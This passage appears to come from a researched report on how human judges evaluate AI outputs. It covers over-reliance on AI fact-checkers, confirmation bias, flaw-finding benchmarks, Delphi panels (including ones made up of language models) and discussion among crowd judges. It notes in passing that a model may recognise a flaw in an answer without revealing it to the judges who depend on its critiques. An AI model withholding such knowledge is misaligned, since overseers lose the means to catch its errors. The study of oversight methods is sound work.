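Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict made them much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. This over-reliance isn't visible in the overall accuracy, where 69.8% looks like a small improvement on 67.3%. Bridgers had already said in her talk that a developer has to look separately at the items the AI got wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also warned that a judge who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI.

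People who saw only search results and quotations, and not the AI's verdict, had to reach their own conclusion. They did better when the verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

The harm from over-reliance is better established than the benefit of quotations. With nine comparisons, there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one will look statistically significant by luck, and the result for quotations (p = 0.023) could be one of these. A chart in the paper also gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, which would reduce the benefit from six percentage points to four. The drop in accuracy among people who saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning was much clearer (p < 0.001), and it recurred in a separate test with a bonus for accuracy.

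Judges who got at least 80% of their ratings right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, and did not reduce over-reliance on the AI. It may have made people try harder, since those working without the AI were more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% with the bonus, compared with 61.4% without it). But judges who saw the AI's wrong verdict and its reasoning continued to follow the verdict.

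### How practice changed the results

To combine splitting with quotations, Jain and colleagues collected more verdicts from people who saw the search results and quotations. The majority vote on the 280 difficult sentences was now right 84.5% of the time, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This is the paper's best result, but people from the earlier experiments could take part, so some of the judges had more practice than those who produced the 89.3% result.

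A later round with the same pool of people suggests that practice explains much of the difference. By then, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Splitting still beat the AI alone, with 90.3% accuracy when people had no assistance and 90.5% when they saw quotations. On the difficult sentences, the full report, including the AI's confidence, now lowered individual judges' accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

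Splitting worked in every round, but the benefit of quotations nearly disappeared once the judges had more experience. A developer who tests an assistant on new recruits and then uses it for months could end up paying for it after it has stopped helping. The sentences also date from late 2023 and early 2024, and a better AI fact-checker might leave fewer items on which ordinary people outperform it.

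### When the judge believes the system is usually right

Most people who review AI outputs know that the system is usually right, and this belief can affect how they check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Confirmation Bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and to give it too much weight.

Recchia and colleagues started with data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than those who didn't (4.5 compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's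 answer to the rest, rather than catching its mistakes by questioning it.

A team can be more accurate this way than either of its members, even if nobody checks any answers. Suppose the model is right on 70% of questions, whatever the subject, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions. If the person answers those and copies the model on the rest, the team is right on 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 76%. Once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer, the team will do no better than the model, and the person will have no way to catch its remaining mistakes.

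The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because a hard question could lead to both a long conversation and a wrong answer. However, the explanation fits Recchia and colleagues' finding of no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on another set of questions that Bowman and colleagues had asked. These were about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, so few could have known the answers themselves.

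They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people with its help were right 69% of the time. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score alone.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probability. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes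 and gave a final probability. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly.

People with the research questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, which is not a significant difference. After about 16 hours of research each, participants in both groups did slightly worse on average than they would have by copying GPT-4 every time. Their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose after the research, which was meant to test those answers.

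Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no problem. Suppose a judge is initially 75% sure of the AI's answer, and research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research finds nothing, the judge should then be about 81% sure. But research should lower the judge's *average* confidence in wrong answers from 75% to about 57% (0.7 × 81%), because confidence falls to zero in the 30% of cases where research exposes the error. An increase in average confidence in wrong answers therefore suggests that participants misread what they found or gave too much weight to finding nothing.

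Participants' explanations are consistent with this. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another leaned towards the AI's answer on a legal question because the AI was right more often than not. Their research helped a little, since confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

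GPT-4's suggested research questions had an obvious weakness, because the same model had given the wrong answers. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those it had labelled high priority. Participants often could not tell which suggestions were worth following, and many of the suggestions would have taken far longer than 20 minutes to follow properly.

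Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so the experiment cannot show what the same people would have concluded without it. The assistance that seemed to help in DeepMind's experiments left out the AI's verdict, and it would be informative to run a version of Recchia and colleagues' study that also left it out. They caution that experts, or people using a more elaborate procedure, might be less susceptible. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, recommends testing whether extra time helps or harms judges whose first belief is wrong.

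### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

A judge can reject a flawed answer without finding what is wrong with it. For example, an assistant might complain that the letter about the parking fine, which gave 60 days to appeal instead of 28, leaves out the office's phone number. A judge who rejects the letter for that reason reaches the right verdict by luck, and may approve the next version if it includes the phone number but still says 60 days.

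*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, built to test for this problem. Experts recorded the error in most of the flawed solutions. A judge has to say whether a solution is flawed and, if so, identify the flaw.

Saying what is wrong with a solution can be much harder than recognising that it is flawed. In the medical set, the clinician who served as a baseline identified the error in 34% of the flawed solutions, while the best AI model identified it in 80%. Another set contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. Human experts explained what was wrong with the reasoning in 26% of these, and the best model did so in 40%. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at recognising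 flawed solutions but worse at saying what was wrong with them.

These figures are rough because an AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and experts sometimes disagreed about what the error was. The study tested only AI models and unassisted experts, so it does not show how often judges with an AI assistant reject an answer for the wrong reason.

In the work on summaries, labellers who were shown critiques made more than one criticism per misleading summary on average, but still missed the intended flaw more than half the time. A developer who counted only low ratings would have overestimated how well these labellers were doing. Asking judges to mark the error as well as give a verdict would show whether they had found the intended flaw, at least on test items where that flaw is known.

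### What the assistant does not know

However a developer uses the assistant, the judges come to depend on its knowledge. If it fails to flag a false claim, they are less likely to check that claim, and if it is wrong about the subject, its critiques will mislead everyone who reads them, however many judges there are.

The risk is greatest when the assistant resembles the system it is checking. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write summaries and to criticise them, and DeepMind's fact-checker was a Gemini model checking Gemini's sentences. A web search can supply facts that the model lacks, but the model still chooses what to search for and which quotations to show. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can recognise that an answer is flawed even when it cannot, or does not, describe the flaw. A judge who sees only the model's critiques would not know that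 it had recognised a problem.

Inserting known errors, as McAleese and colleagues did, shows how often an assistant misses errors of that kind, but they note that inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally. Experts can also check a random sample of the outputs that the assistant confidently judged correct. In DeepMind's data, 100 such sentences would contain about eight errors. Finding them takes someone with knowledge the assistant lacks, or with the time to look it up.

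## Experiments on the Delphi method

Judges can also learn from one another, and the Delphi method lets them do so anonymously and without meeting. Ideally, a judge can then change the others' minds by pointing out something important, but not by being loud or senior.

The Delphi method comes from RAND, a Californian research organisation that advised the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presented it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts by sending them a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback in between. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey wanted to know whether it worked. He guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were recently finished, under way or planned, many of them industrial forecasts of new technology.

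### The procedure, round by round

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version:

1. The organiser asks the panel members separately which issues matter, and turns their replies into a questionnaire.
2. Each member answers the questionnaire with numbers. The organiser calculates the median, which is the middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.
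3. The members see this summary and may revise their answers. The organiser may ask anyone whose answer lies outside the quartiles to explain it, and passes the explanations on without names.
4. The organiser repeats the third step until the answers settle, then takes the median or mean of the last round as the panel's answer.

Asking participants to explain their answers is an old part of the method. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) invited everyone whose answer fell outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. However, most experimenters simplify the procedure by writing the questions themselves, stopping after two or three rounds and often leaving out the explanations.

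Dalkey designed the method around three problems with meetings. The person who talks most has the most influence, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the members' own interests instead of helping to answer the question. And people give in to the majority. Anonymity protects members from a dominant colleague, and the repeated rounds let them change their minds without losing face. Controlled feedback keeps the discussion on the question. The statistical summary includes everyone's answer, and members don't have to agree because the organiser can average answers that still differ.

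### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an AI system how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. The system says 23, which sounds far too low but is correct, and its explanation is good apart from some repetition. On a scale from 0 to 10, the right score is 8. Seven judges give it

3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9

Only the last two know that 23 is correct. The judges then read a summary and score the answer again. The result depends on who gives way:

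| | Scores | Median | Average distance from 8 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Round two, if the others move towards those who know | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Round two, if those who know give way | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The spread shrinks in both cases, and it shrinks more when the panel gets the answer wrong. A manager who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the wrong panel. The median in the last row is no worse than at the start, but the second round still loses useful information. After the first round, a developer could see that two judges liked the answer much more than the rest did, and could ask them why. After the second round, the developer can no longer see that disagreement because no judge scores the answer above 6.

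The form of the feedback could determine which way the panel's answers move. If the judges see only that the median is 5 and the quartiles are 4 and 8, the judges who gave 3 and 9 learn that their answers are unusual, but not who is right. An explanation is more useful because the other judges can check it. For example, one judge might point out that 23 people form 253 pairs, any of which might share a birthday. But under the classical rule, the organiser would ask only the judges who gave 3 and 9 to explain their answers. The judge who gave 8 might have the clearest explanation, and the others would never read it.

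### What Dalkey found

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. Groups of 11 to 30 students answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Dalkey chose questions whose answers he could look up but the students could only estimate. The highest estimate for a question was often 10,000 times the lowest.

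The students saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers and then answered again. Of the 220 group medians, 89 (about 40%) became more accurate, 51 (23%) became less accurate and 80 stayed the same. In each of the 11 groups, the median improved at least as often as it worsened, so the benefit is probably real, but it was small and much smaller than the rise in agreement.

Thinking again without feedback did not help. When one group answered 20 questions a second time without seeing a summary, nine of its medians improved and nine got worse. In another group, four improved and seven got worse. A control group that saw the summary improved on eight and got worse on five. With so few questions, luck could explain any one of these results.

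Two further experiments compared Delphi with discussion. In the first, two groups of five graduate students answered half of 20 questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, 23 people answered separately, saw the summary, answered again and then talked in groups of two or three before giving a final answer. The summary improved eight medians and worsened four, while the discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

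Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that worked however they liked were more accurate on two. Campbell then asked everyone to meet and discuss a few of the forecasts. The meetings worsened seven of the nine forecasts that the Delphi groups discussed, but improved six of nine for the other groups. Discussion may have helped the other groups because their forecasts had more room for improvement, but nine forecasts are too few to be sure.

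### Who changes their mind

A panel's median changes only if the person in the middle changes their answer or someone crosses from one side of the median to the other. If everyone just moves closer to the median, the panel agrees more but its answer stays the same. Dalkey therefore had to explain why the second round improved the answers.

Part of his explanation is that people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it. Suppose six judges score an answer whose right score is 8. Three are confident and average 7, and the other three are unsure and average 3, so the panel's average is 5. If the confident judges keep their scores and the unsure ones move to 5, the panel's average rises to 6. This is closer to the right score, although the unsure judges learned only what the others had said.

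The same arithmetic can also make a panel less accurate. If the confident judges average 3 and the unsure ones average 7, the unsure ones again move to 5, and the panel's average falls from 5 to 4. Delphi helps only when the members who keep their answers are the more accurate ones. Dalkey's students met that condition on questions about telephones and suicides, but judges of AI outputs may not. For example, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface made people more confident when they missed an error, and confident people have little reason to change their answers.

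The accuracy of the people who kept their answers did not explain all of the improvement. Dalkey found that distance from the median and distance from the truth both predicted how far people changed their answers, but distance from the median had a much stronger effect. The weaker effect of the truth suggests that some people remembered or worked out something useful when they had to think again. Most of the change was towards the median, though, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred".

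He also found that when the students' first answers to a question were far apart, the median tended to be further from the truth. The students' ratings of their own knowledge also helped predict the error. When those ratings were high on average, the median was typically off by about 15% if the first answers were close together and by a factor of nearly five if they were far apart, although few questions fell into the second group. The same spread went with a larger error after feedback than before it, because the answers had moved closer together without becoming equally more accurate. A developer who runs a Delphi panel should therefore keep the first-round scores and use their spread to pick out the items that need a closer look.

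Individual self-ratings were much less useful. Dalkey picked out the students who rated themselves most knowledgeable, but this subgroup was never generally more accurate than the whole group. The average rating seems to have measured how hard the question was, rather than who could answer it.

### Delphi against averages and meetings

Many researchers have since run comparisons of this kind. Rowe and Wright counted the results in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). In a statistical group, people have no contact with each other and the researchers average their answers. An interacting group discusses the question freely and gives one answer.

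| Delphi compared with | Studies in which Delphi did better | No clear difference | Studies in which Delphi did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Interacting groups | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If Delphi made no difference, it would win 12 or more of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time. But counting wins gives narrow and wide ones the same weight, and many of these were narrow. In the studies listed in Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter, only five of Delphi's 12 wins over statistical groups were statistically significant, and two of those five may come from the same data. In another five, Delphi was ahead on most questions or by a margin that could be due to luck. Delphi won the remaining two only under certain conditions. In one, it improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would.

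The other experiment in which Delphi did better only under some conditions, by Jolson and Rossow in 1971, is more relevant to choosing judges. They ran separate panels of computing company staff and naval personnel. Each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on other questions. Similarly, Riggs found in 1983 that Delphi improved students' forecasts of college football results more for a game they knew more about. Dalkey had suggested that a panel loses little by including people who know less, because they improve most between rounds. That is plausible if somebody else on the panel knows the answer, but otherwise the members can only move towards one another's guesses.

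Fewer studies have compared Delphi with interacting groups. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) removed two studies that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions. Delphi was more accurate in three of the remaining studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. In one of the ties, all the members had the same information, so they had little to teach one another under either procedure.

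Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. The closest alternative is the nominal group technique, in which people write an answer, discuss the question face to face and then write a final answer in private. This technique was more accurate than Delphi in two studies, less accurate in one and not notably different in three. Keeping final answers private may therefore matter more than avoiding face-to-face discussion.

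### The size of the gain

Graefe and Armstrong's experiment gives a better idea of how much accuracy a developer would gain than a count of wins, which doesn't measure the size of the gain. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and eleven groups used each of four procedures. Each group answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. For example, one question stated that people aged 65 and over were 4.1% of the US population in 1900, and asked for the percentage in 2000. In the prediction markets, students bought and sold shares whose final value depended on the right answer, so the last price served as the group's estimate.

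| Procedure | Average error, in percentage points | Improvement on a plain average of first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Free discussion | 7.21 | not measured |

The differences in error between the four procedures were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than free discussion on two of the ten questions and never significantly less accurate.

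The last column is more informative because it compares each group's result with its members' first answers. The Delphi result was 3.6 points closer to the truth than a typical individual's first answer. Averaging the first answers would have achieved about 3.1 of those points, so roughly 85% of the benefit came from having several people and only 15% from the feedback and the second round. Even 15% may be too high, because Graefe and Armstrong compared the *median* of the second answers with the *mean* of the first. Extreme answers affect the median less, so switching to it could account for some of the half-point gain.

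Instead of asking five people to answer twice, the developer could have asked ten people once. Under the formula for pooled ratings given earlier, if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from five judges to ten cuts the typical error by about 8%, close to the cut of about 9% from Delphi in this experiment. If the correlation were 0.1, the extra judges would cut the error by about 18% and would clearly be the better choice, but at 0.5 they would cut it by only 4%. This comparison assumes that a revised answer costs as much as a new one, though revising is probably quicker. A second round makes most sense when the available judges tend to make the same mistakes and at least one of them knows something the others don't.

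The students in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment had roughly the same general knowledge, so they had little to tell one another. The researchers expected structured procedures to help more when each member has different information. A panel reviewing an AI system's medical advice might include a pharmacist who notices a dangerous combination of drugs and a nurse who notices that patients will misread the instructions. They have more to gain from seeing each other's notes than five students guessing the same percentage. The student groups also had no bosses. Free discussion would probably do worse in a company, where a junior employee may hesitate to contradict a manager.

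The students liked talking, and they rated the nominal groups best on most measures and the markets worst. Delphi members reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers, while people who met face to face were the least confident. Satisfaction is a poor reason to choose a procedure, but a labelling team that dislikes its procedure may put less effort into it.

### Averages or reasons

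The classical method gives panel members both a summary of the answers and some of the reasons behind them. Dalkey tested whether the reasons helped. One group of students saw only medians and quartiles between rounds. In another group, students also wrote down their reasons if their second answers lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers, and everyone read a summary of these reasons before the third round. The reasons did not make the answers more accurate or increase the improvement between rounds.

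Rowe and Wright (1996) reached a different result, which they describe in their later chapter. They compared panels that simply made their forecasts again, panels that saw their own averages, and panels that saw their members' reasons without the averages. The panels that saw reasons improved most. Their members changed their forecasts less often than members of the other panels did, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. Members of the other panels made larger changes that did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

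The experiments probably had different results because the reasons differed in content and in how they were collected and presented. Dalkey's students could support their guesses about telephones in Africa with little more than other guesses. He noted that none of his experiments had fed back hard information, which he thought might work better than "piling opinion on opinion". His students also saw the median along with the reasons, so they could move their answers towards it without reading the arguments. He collected reasons only from people with unusual answers, whereas Rowe and Wright let every member give one.

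Feedback that consists only of averages may not help. Rowe and Wright cite two studies, from 1982 and 1984, in which panels that saw feedback did no better than people who answered again without it, and may have done worse. Dalkey had found the opposite, but he used few questions. One explanation is that people who see only an average learn what others think but can't judge whether the others are right. The average can therefore create the pressure to conform that Delphi was supposed to remove. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, also warn that group pressure in Delphi may produce conformity, although they consider the method under-used.

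Dalkey suggested, and planned to test, a weaker form of feedback. The organiser could tell each member only how their answer ranks, for instance that it is higher than 80% of the others. This would give the member a reason to reconsider without giving them a number to copy. For a judge comparing two AI outputs, the equivalent might be to show the reasons for each choice but not how many people made it.

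Rowe and Wright recommend giving panel members the median or mean together with everyone's reasons. Their experiment supports giving reasons more than giving averages, since the panels that improved most saw no averages. An earlier study by Best (1974) found that averages with reasons could lead to more accurate answers than averages alone. Neither result shows that averages help once people have the reasons.

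Their other recommendations have less evidence behind them. They suggest five to 20 panel members, but one study found no clear difference between panels of five, seven, nine and 11, and another found none between three, seven and 11. They suggest three rounds of structured questions. In one study, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it rose until the fourth. More rounds also cause more people to drop out. They advise weighting everyone equally, because self-rated expertise has often been unrelated to accuracy. One study improved its estimates by keeping only the people who did well on an outside measure of expertise, but keeping only the most confident people didn't help.

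### Sackman's critique

RAND invented the Delphi method, but one of its researchers, Sackman (1974), concluded in *Delphi Assessment* that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, in principle and probably in practice. He accepted that it might have some value as an informal way to generate ideas. For anything more, he wanted properly designed questionnaires and experiments, with help from social scientists trained in psychological measurement. He urged people to stop using Delphi until experiments had established its principles and methods.

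In the full report, which RAND published, he charged that the answers of experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable, so a panel's expertise might add nothing except prestige. He also charged that users presented collections of raw opinion as if they were predictions, and that the experts' reputation gave the results an authority that the procedure did not justify.

Dalkey had already conceded some of this, writing that systematic procedures lend the outcome an air of objectivity that "may or may not be spurious" and that Delphi was open to misuse. His experiments with self-ratings also support Sackman's doubts about identifying experts. Jolson and Rossow's experiment is evidence against them, since their panels improved only in their own fields.

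Researchers have since run many of the experiments that Sackman demanded. Of the 16 comparisons with statistical groups in Rowe and Wright's count, 12 appeared after 1974, and most of them favour Delphi at least slightly, so it is no longer fair to call the method untested. However, most of the experimenters used simplified versions, usually with students as panellists. Rowe and Wright admit that, on a harsh interpretation, the studies tested different techniques, so little can be learned from them about Delphi in general. They prefer to treat these techniques as variations on one loosely defined method, and to use the studies to learn what works.

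Sackman's objection remains strongest where nobody can check the result. In a laboratory, researchers can show that a panel's second answer is closer to the truth. A company that asks 20 experts when a technology will arrive gets an estimate and a measure of agreement, but the worked example shows that agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### Using Delphi to judge AI outputs

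Delphi panels usually estimate numbers, while judges in AI training often choose between two answers. This difference matters when a developer fits a reward model to the judges' votes. Suppose five of seven judges prefer answer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score should be about 0.9 points above B's. If the judges then see the count and one of them switches from B to join the majority, the vote becomes six to one and A's lead doubles to about 1.8 points, although nobody has learned anything about the answers. Training on second-round votes therefore makes the reward model overconfident whenever judges change their votes only to fit in.

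Many verdicts also involve values. Dalkey tested only factual questions, but he proposed three signs that a panel's value judgements were more than arbitrary. The spread of individual judgements should be reasonable, without most people being scattered across the whole scale or split between its two ends. The judgements should converge after feedback, and two similar panels should reach similar results. He noted some evidence that purely personal preferences hardly converge. His tests could help a developer check whether a panel is judging something definite, such as whether an answer is easy to follow. They can't rule out a shared bias, though, since two panels that both favour long answers would pass all three.

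People also rate the difficulty of the tasks that developers give to AI systems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 guides for scoring it. Each guide covers one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and has levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three examples for each level. A puzzle about someone who looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that a friend has moved it, might score 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model then rated 16,108 tasks on all 18 scales. Its ratings agreed with people's, which is some evidence that the guides are clear.

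When people's ratings serve as the standard for an automated rater, how they settle disagreements matters. They could meet and talk until they agree on a number. This is quick, and they may discover that they read the guide differently, in which case the guide needs a clearer definition. But they know who holds which view, they may defer to whoever wrote the guide, and one agreed number replaces the spread of first ratings. In a Delphi, they would rate separately, read unsigned reasons and rate again, and the first ratings would be kept as a record of which tasks were hard to rate. With either method, an error that everyone accepts becomes part of the standard, and an automated rater that repeats it thousands of times will appear accurate.

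*(Ψ) PSI-Delphi*, a December 2025 technical report by Khan and Prithula, replaces the human panel with three language models (Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3). The models score, from 5 to 10, how strongly regulation of AI in education should protect each of six things, including students, educational records and society at large. Each model must first restate the task in its own words, and the organisers exclude any whose restatement is wrong. The models then give scores with reasons, read one another's anonymised scores and reasons, and score again. The organisers repeat this until two statistical measures show enough agreement, then use the average score as the final weight. Khan and Prithula cite three other 2025 projects that use AI models in place of or alongside human Delphi panel members.

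Their question has no right answer, so the procedure can show only that the models agree. Models trained on much of the same text are likely to share errors, which more rounds may not remove. A model that tends to adopt the opinions it reads would also bring the panel closer to agreement, whether or not those opinions are well supported. Khan and Prithula suggest the method for early exploration and for testing how much a conclusion depends on the chosen weights, and do not present it as a replacement for human experts. Before using such a panel for anything more, a developer could run it on questions with known answers and check whether the last round is more accurate than the first.

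With human panels, Delphi may be better suited to writing grading criteria than to judging individual outputs. Three rounds with seven people require 21 answers, which is a lot for judging one poem but not for writing a rule that will affect thousands of verdicts. The classical method also starts by asking experts which issues matter, which is what people writing grading criteria need to know. In the parking example, a lawyer on the panel might propose that any answer about appeals must give the correct deadline. The others could then rate how important this is without knowing who proposed it. The criteria would still need testing on outputs with known faults, because a panel can agree on a list that omits something important.

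None of these experiments trained a model on a Delphi panel's verdicts, so they do not show whether those verdicts produce a better model. Every Delphi panel gives verdicts before and after feedback, so a trial would not need a separate control group of judges. A developer could train one reward model on the first verdicts and another on the final ones, then test both on outputs whose quality is known independently. Adding a third model, trained on single verdicts from a larger group of judges hired for the same total cost, would show whether the later rounds were worth paying for.

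## Experiments on discussion among judges, and disagreement that is not error

In a Delphi panel, judges exchange anonymous notes through an organiser. Judges who talk to each other directly can ask what another judge meant, point to the exact step that went wrong and answer objections. Direct discussion should help a judge who has a good argument, but it also helps one who merely argues well.

### Arguing in pairs

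*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) tested paired argument with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers read a sentence and decided whether it implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules are tricky. For example, holding national office counts as evidence of living in the country, but holding city office does not count as evidence of living in the city. Workers first answered alone and gave their reasons. The software then paired workers with opposite answers, who argued in a chat window until they agreed or gave up.

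A comparison group used an older procedure called MicroTalk, in which workers read one written reason for the opposite answer and could change their minds, but could not reply. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points with discussion and by 6.8 with the written reason. The difference was statistically significant, but the study was small. It used 23 hard questions, with 12 workers in the comparison group and 9 to 16 in each of three batches of discussions.

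Discussion gained about two and a half times as much accuracy per worker as reading a written reason, but each exchange took about 17 times as long. A discussion took 225 seconds of each worker's time on average, much of it spent waiting for the partner, while reading and considering a written reason took 14 seconds. Chen and colleagues think that a developer who only needs ordinary training labels may do better to buy more labels that are less accurate, and to save discussion for test sets and high-stakes decisions, but this advice is good only if the errors are random.

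In a second experiment, 12 workers solved word puzzles. One practice puzzle asked which of "business", "card" and "knot" is related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", because a business is like a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. Discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. The experiment had no comparison group, and workers earned a bonus for ending a discussion with the right answer. The researchers had also chosen puzzles with one best answer, as expert testers confirmed. Anyone who hears that a knot is a unit of speed can see why "knot" is wrong, but judges comparing two essays rarely have such a decisive argument.

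Preparation probably mattered too. In early trials with little training, many discussions failed because one or both workers did not understand the instructions. Chen and colleagues then made workers pass a test, taught them to recognise a good justification, and gave each rule a short name that workers could cite while arguing.

A similar experiment produced a much smaller gain. Schaekermann and colleagues had crowd workers discuss the same kind of question in 2018 and published their data. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 21 questions with known answers and found that accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. The gain was small partly because the analysis included some labels with too little disagreement to require a discussion. Workers had also made the same mistake in about half of all the initial labels, marking a sentence as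 expressing the relationship when it did not, so a worker who had made this mistake would often have been talking to others who had made it too.

### Several small groups instead of one large one

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with an audience of 5,180 at a live event. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each of eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight questions again on their own.

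Averaging the answers agreed by four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the first answers of 1,400 people. On the questions that nobody had discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the improvement.

Discussion had an advantage only when the researchers averaged the answers of several groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of five people's separate first answers, and two groups did no better than ten people. The average of four groups' agreed answers was clearly more accurate than the average of the same 20 people's first answers. Discussion brought answers closer together within each group but moved the groups' answers further apart. Each group therefore made its own errors, which partly cancelled out in the average. If all 20 people had discussed the questions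 as one group, a single persuasive mistake could have affected everyone.

Averaging people's revised answers also worked better when each person came from a different group, with 26% less error on average than when the same number of people came from fewer groups. A developer with 20 judges could apply this by holding four separate discussions and averaging the results.

These findings seem to conflict with earlier research on social influence. Navajas and colleagues cite evidence, notably from a 2011 study by Lorenz and others, that even weak social influence can make a crowd's average less accurate. But in many of the earlier experiments people saw each other's answers without discussing them, so they couldn't check the reasoning behind those answers, and neither could Delphi panels that saw only averages.

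The audience could exchange reasons, and some evidence suggests that people in this situation do. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants rated six descriptions of what their group had done. They gave the highest rating, 7.7 out of 10, to "We shared arguments and reasoned together". People may describe their own group too favourably, but the researchers also simulated seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. The audience's agreed answers were more accurate than those any of these rules would have produced.

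### When the better argument wins

Suppose two judges disagree about which of two answers is correct, so that exactly one of them is right. Let a be the chance that the judge who is right persuades the other, and b the chance that the judge who is wrong does so. Before they talk, half of their verdicts are right. Afterwards, the expected share is

1/2 + (a − b) / 2

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. If both are 0.5, the judges always end up agreeing, but their accuracy stays at 50%.

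In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), three doctoral students rated 43 AI-written suggestions for improving websites, then debated their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.38 to 0.72, although only nine labels changed. Without an independent answer, nobody can tell whether the students corrected mistakes or gave in to one another. Just over half of the disagreements concerned medium-priority suggestions, where the students had struggled to decide how useful a suggestion needed to be. The debate may only have led them to settle on a common threshold.

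The experiments suggest that a is larger than b when listeners can check the arguments and understand the rules. An argument that listeners cannot check may persuade them just because the speaker sounds sure. Chen and colleagues read their transcripts and attributed 79% of the changes of mind about where people had lived to a convincing argument and 18% to learning the rules. In the word puzzles, 55% came from a convincing argument and 28% from agreeing on what a word meant.

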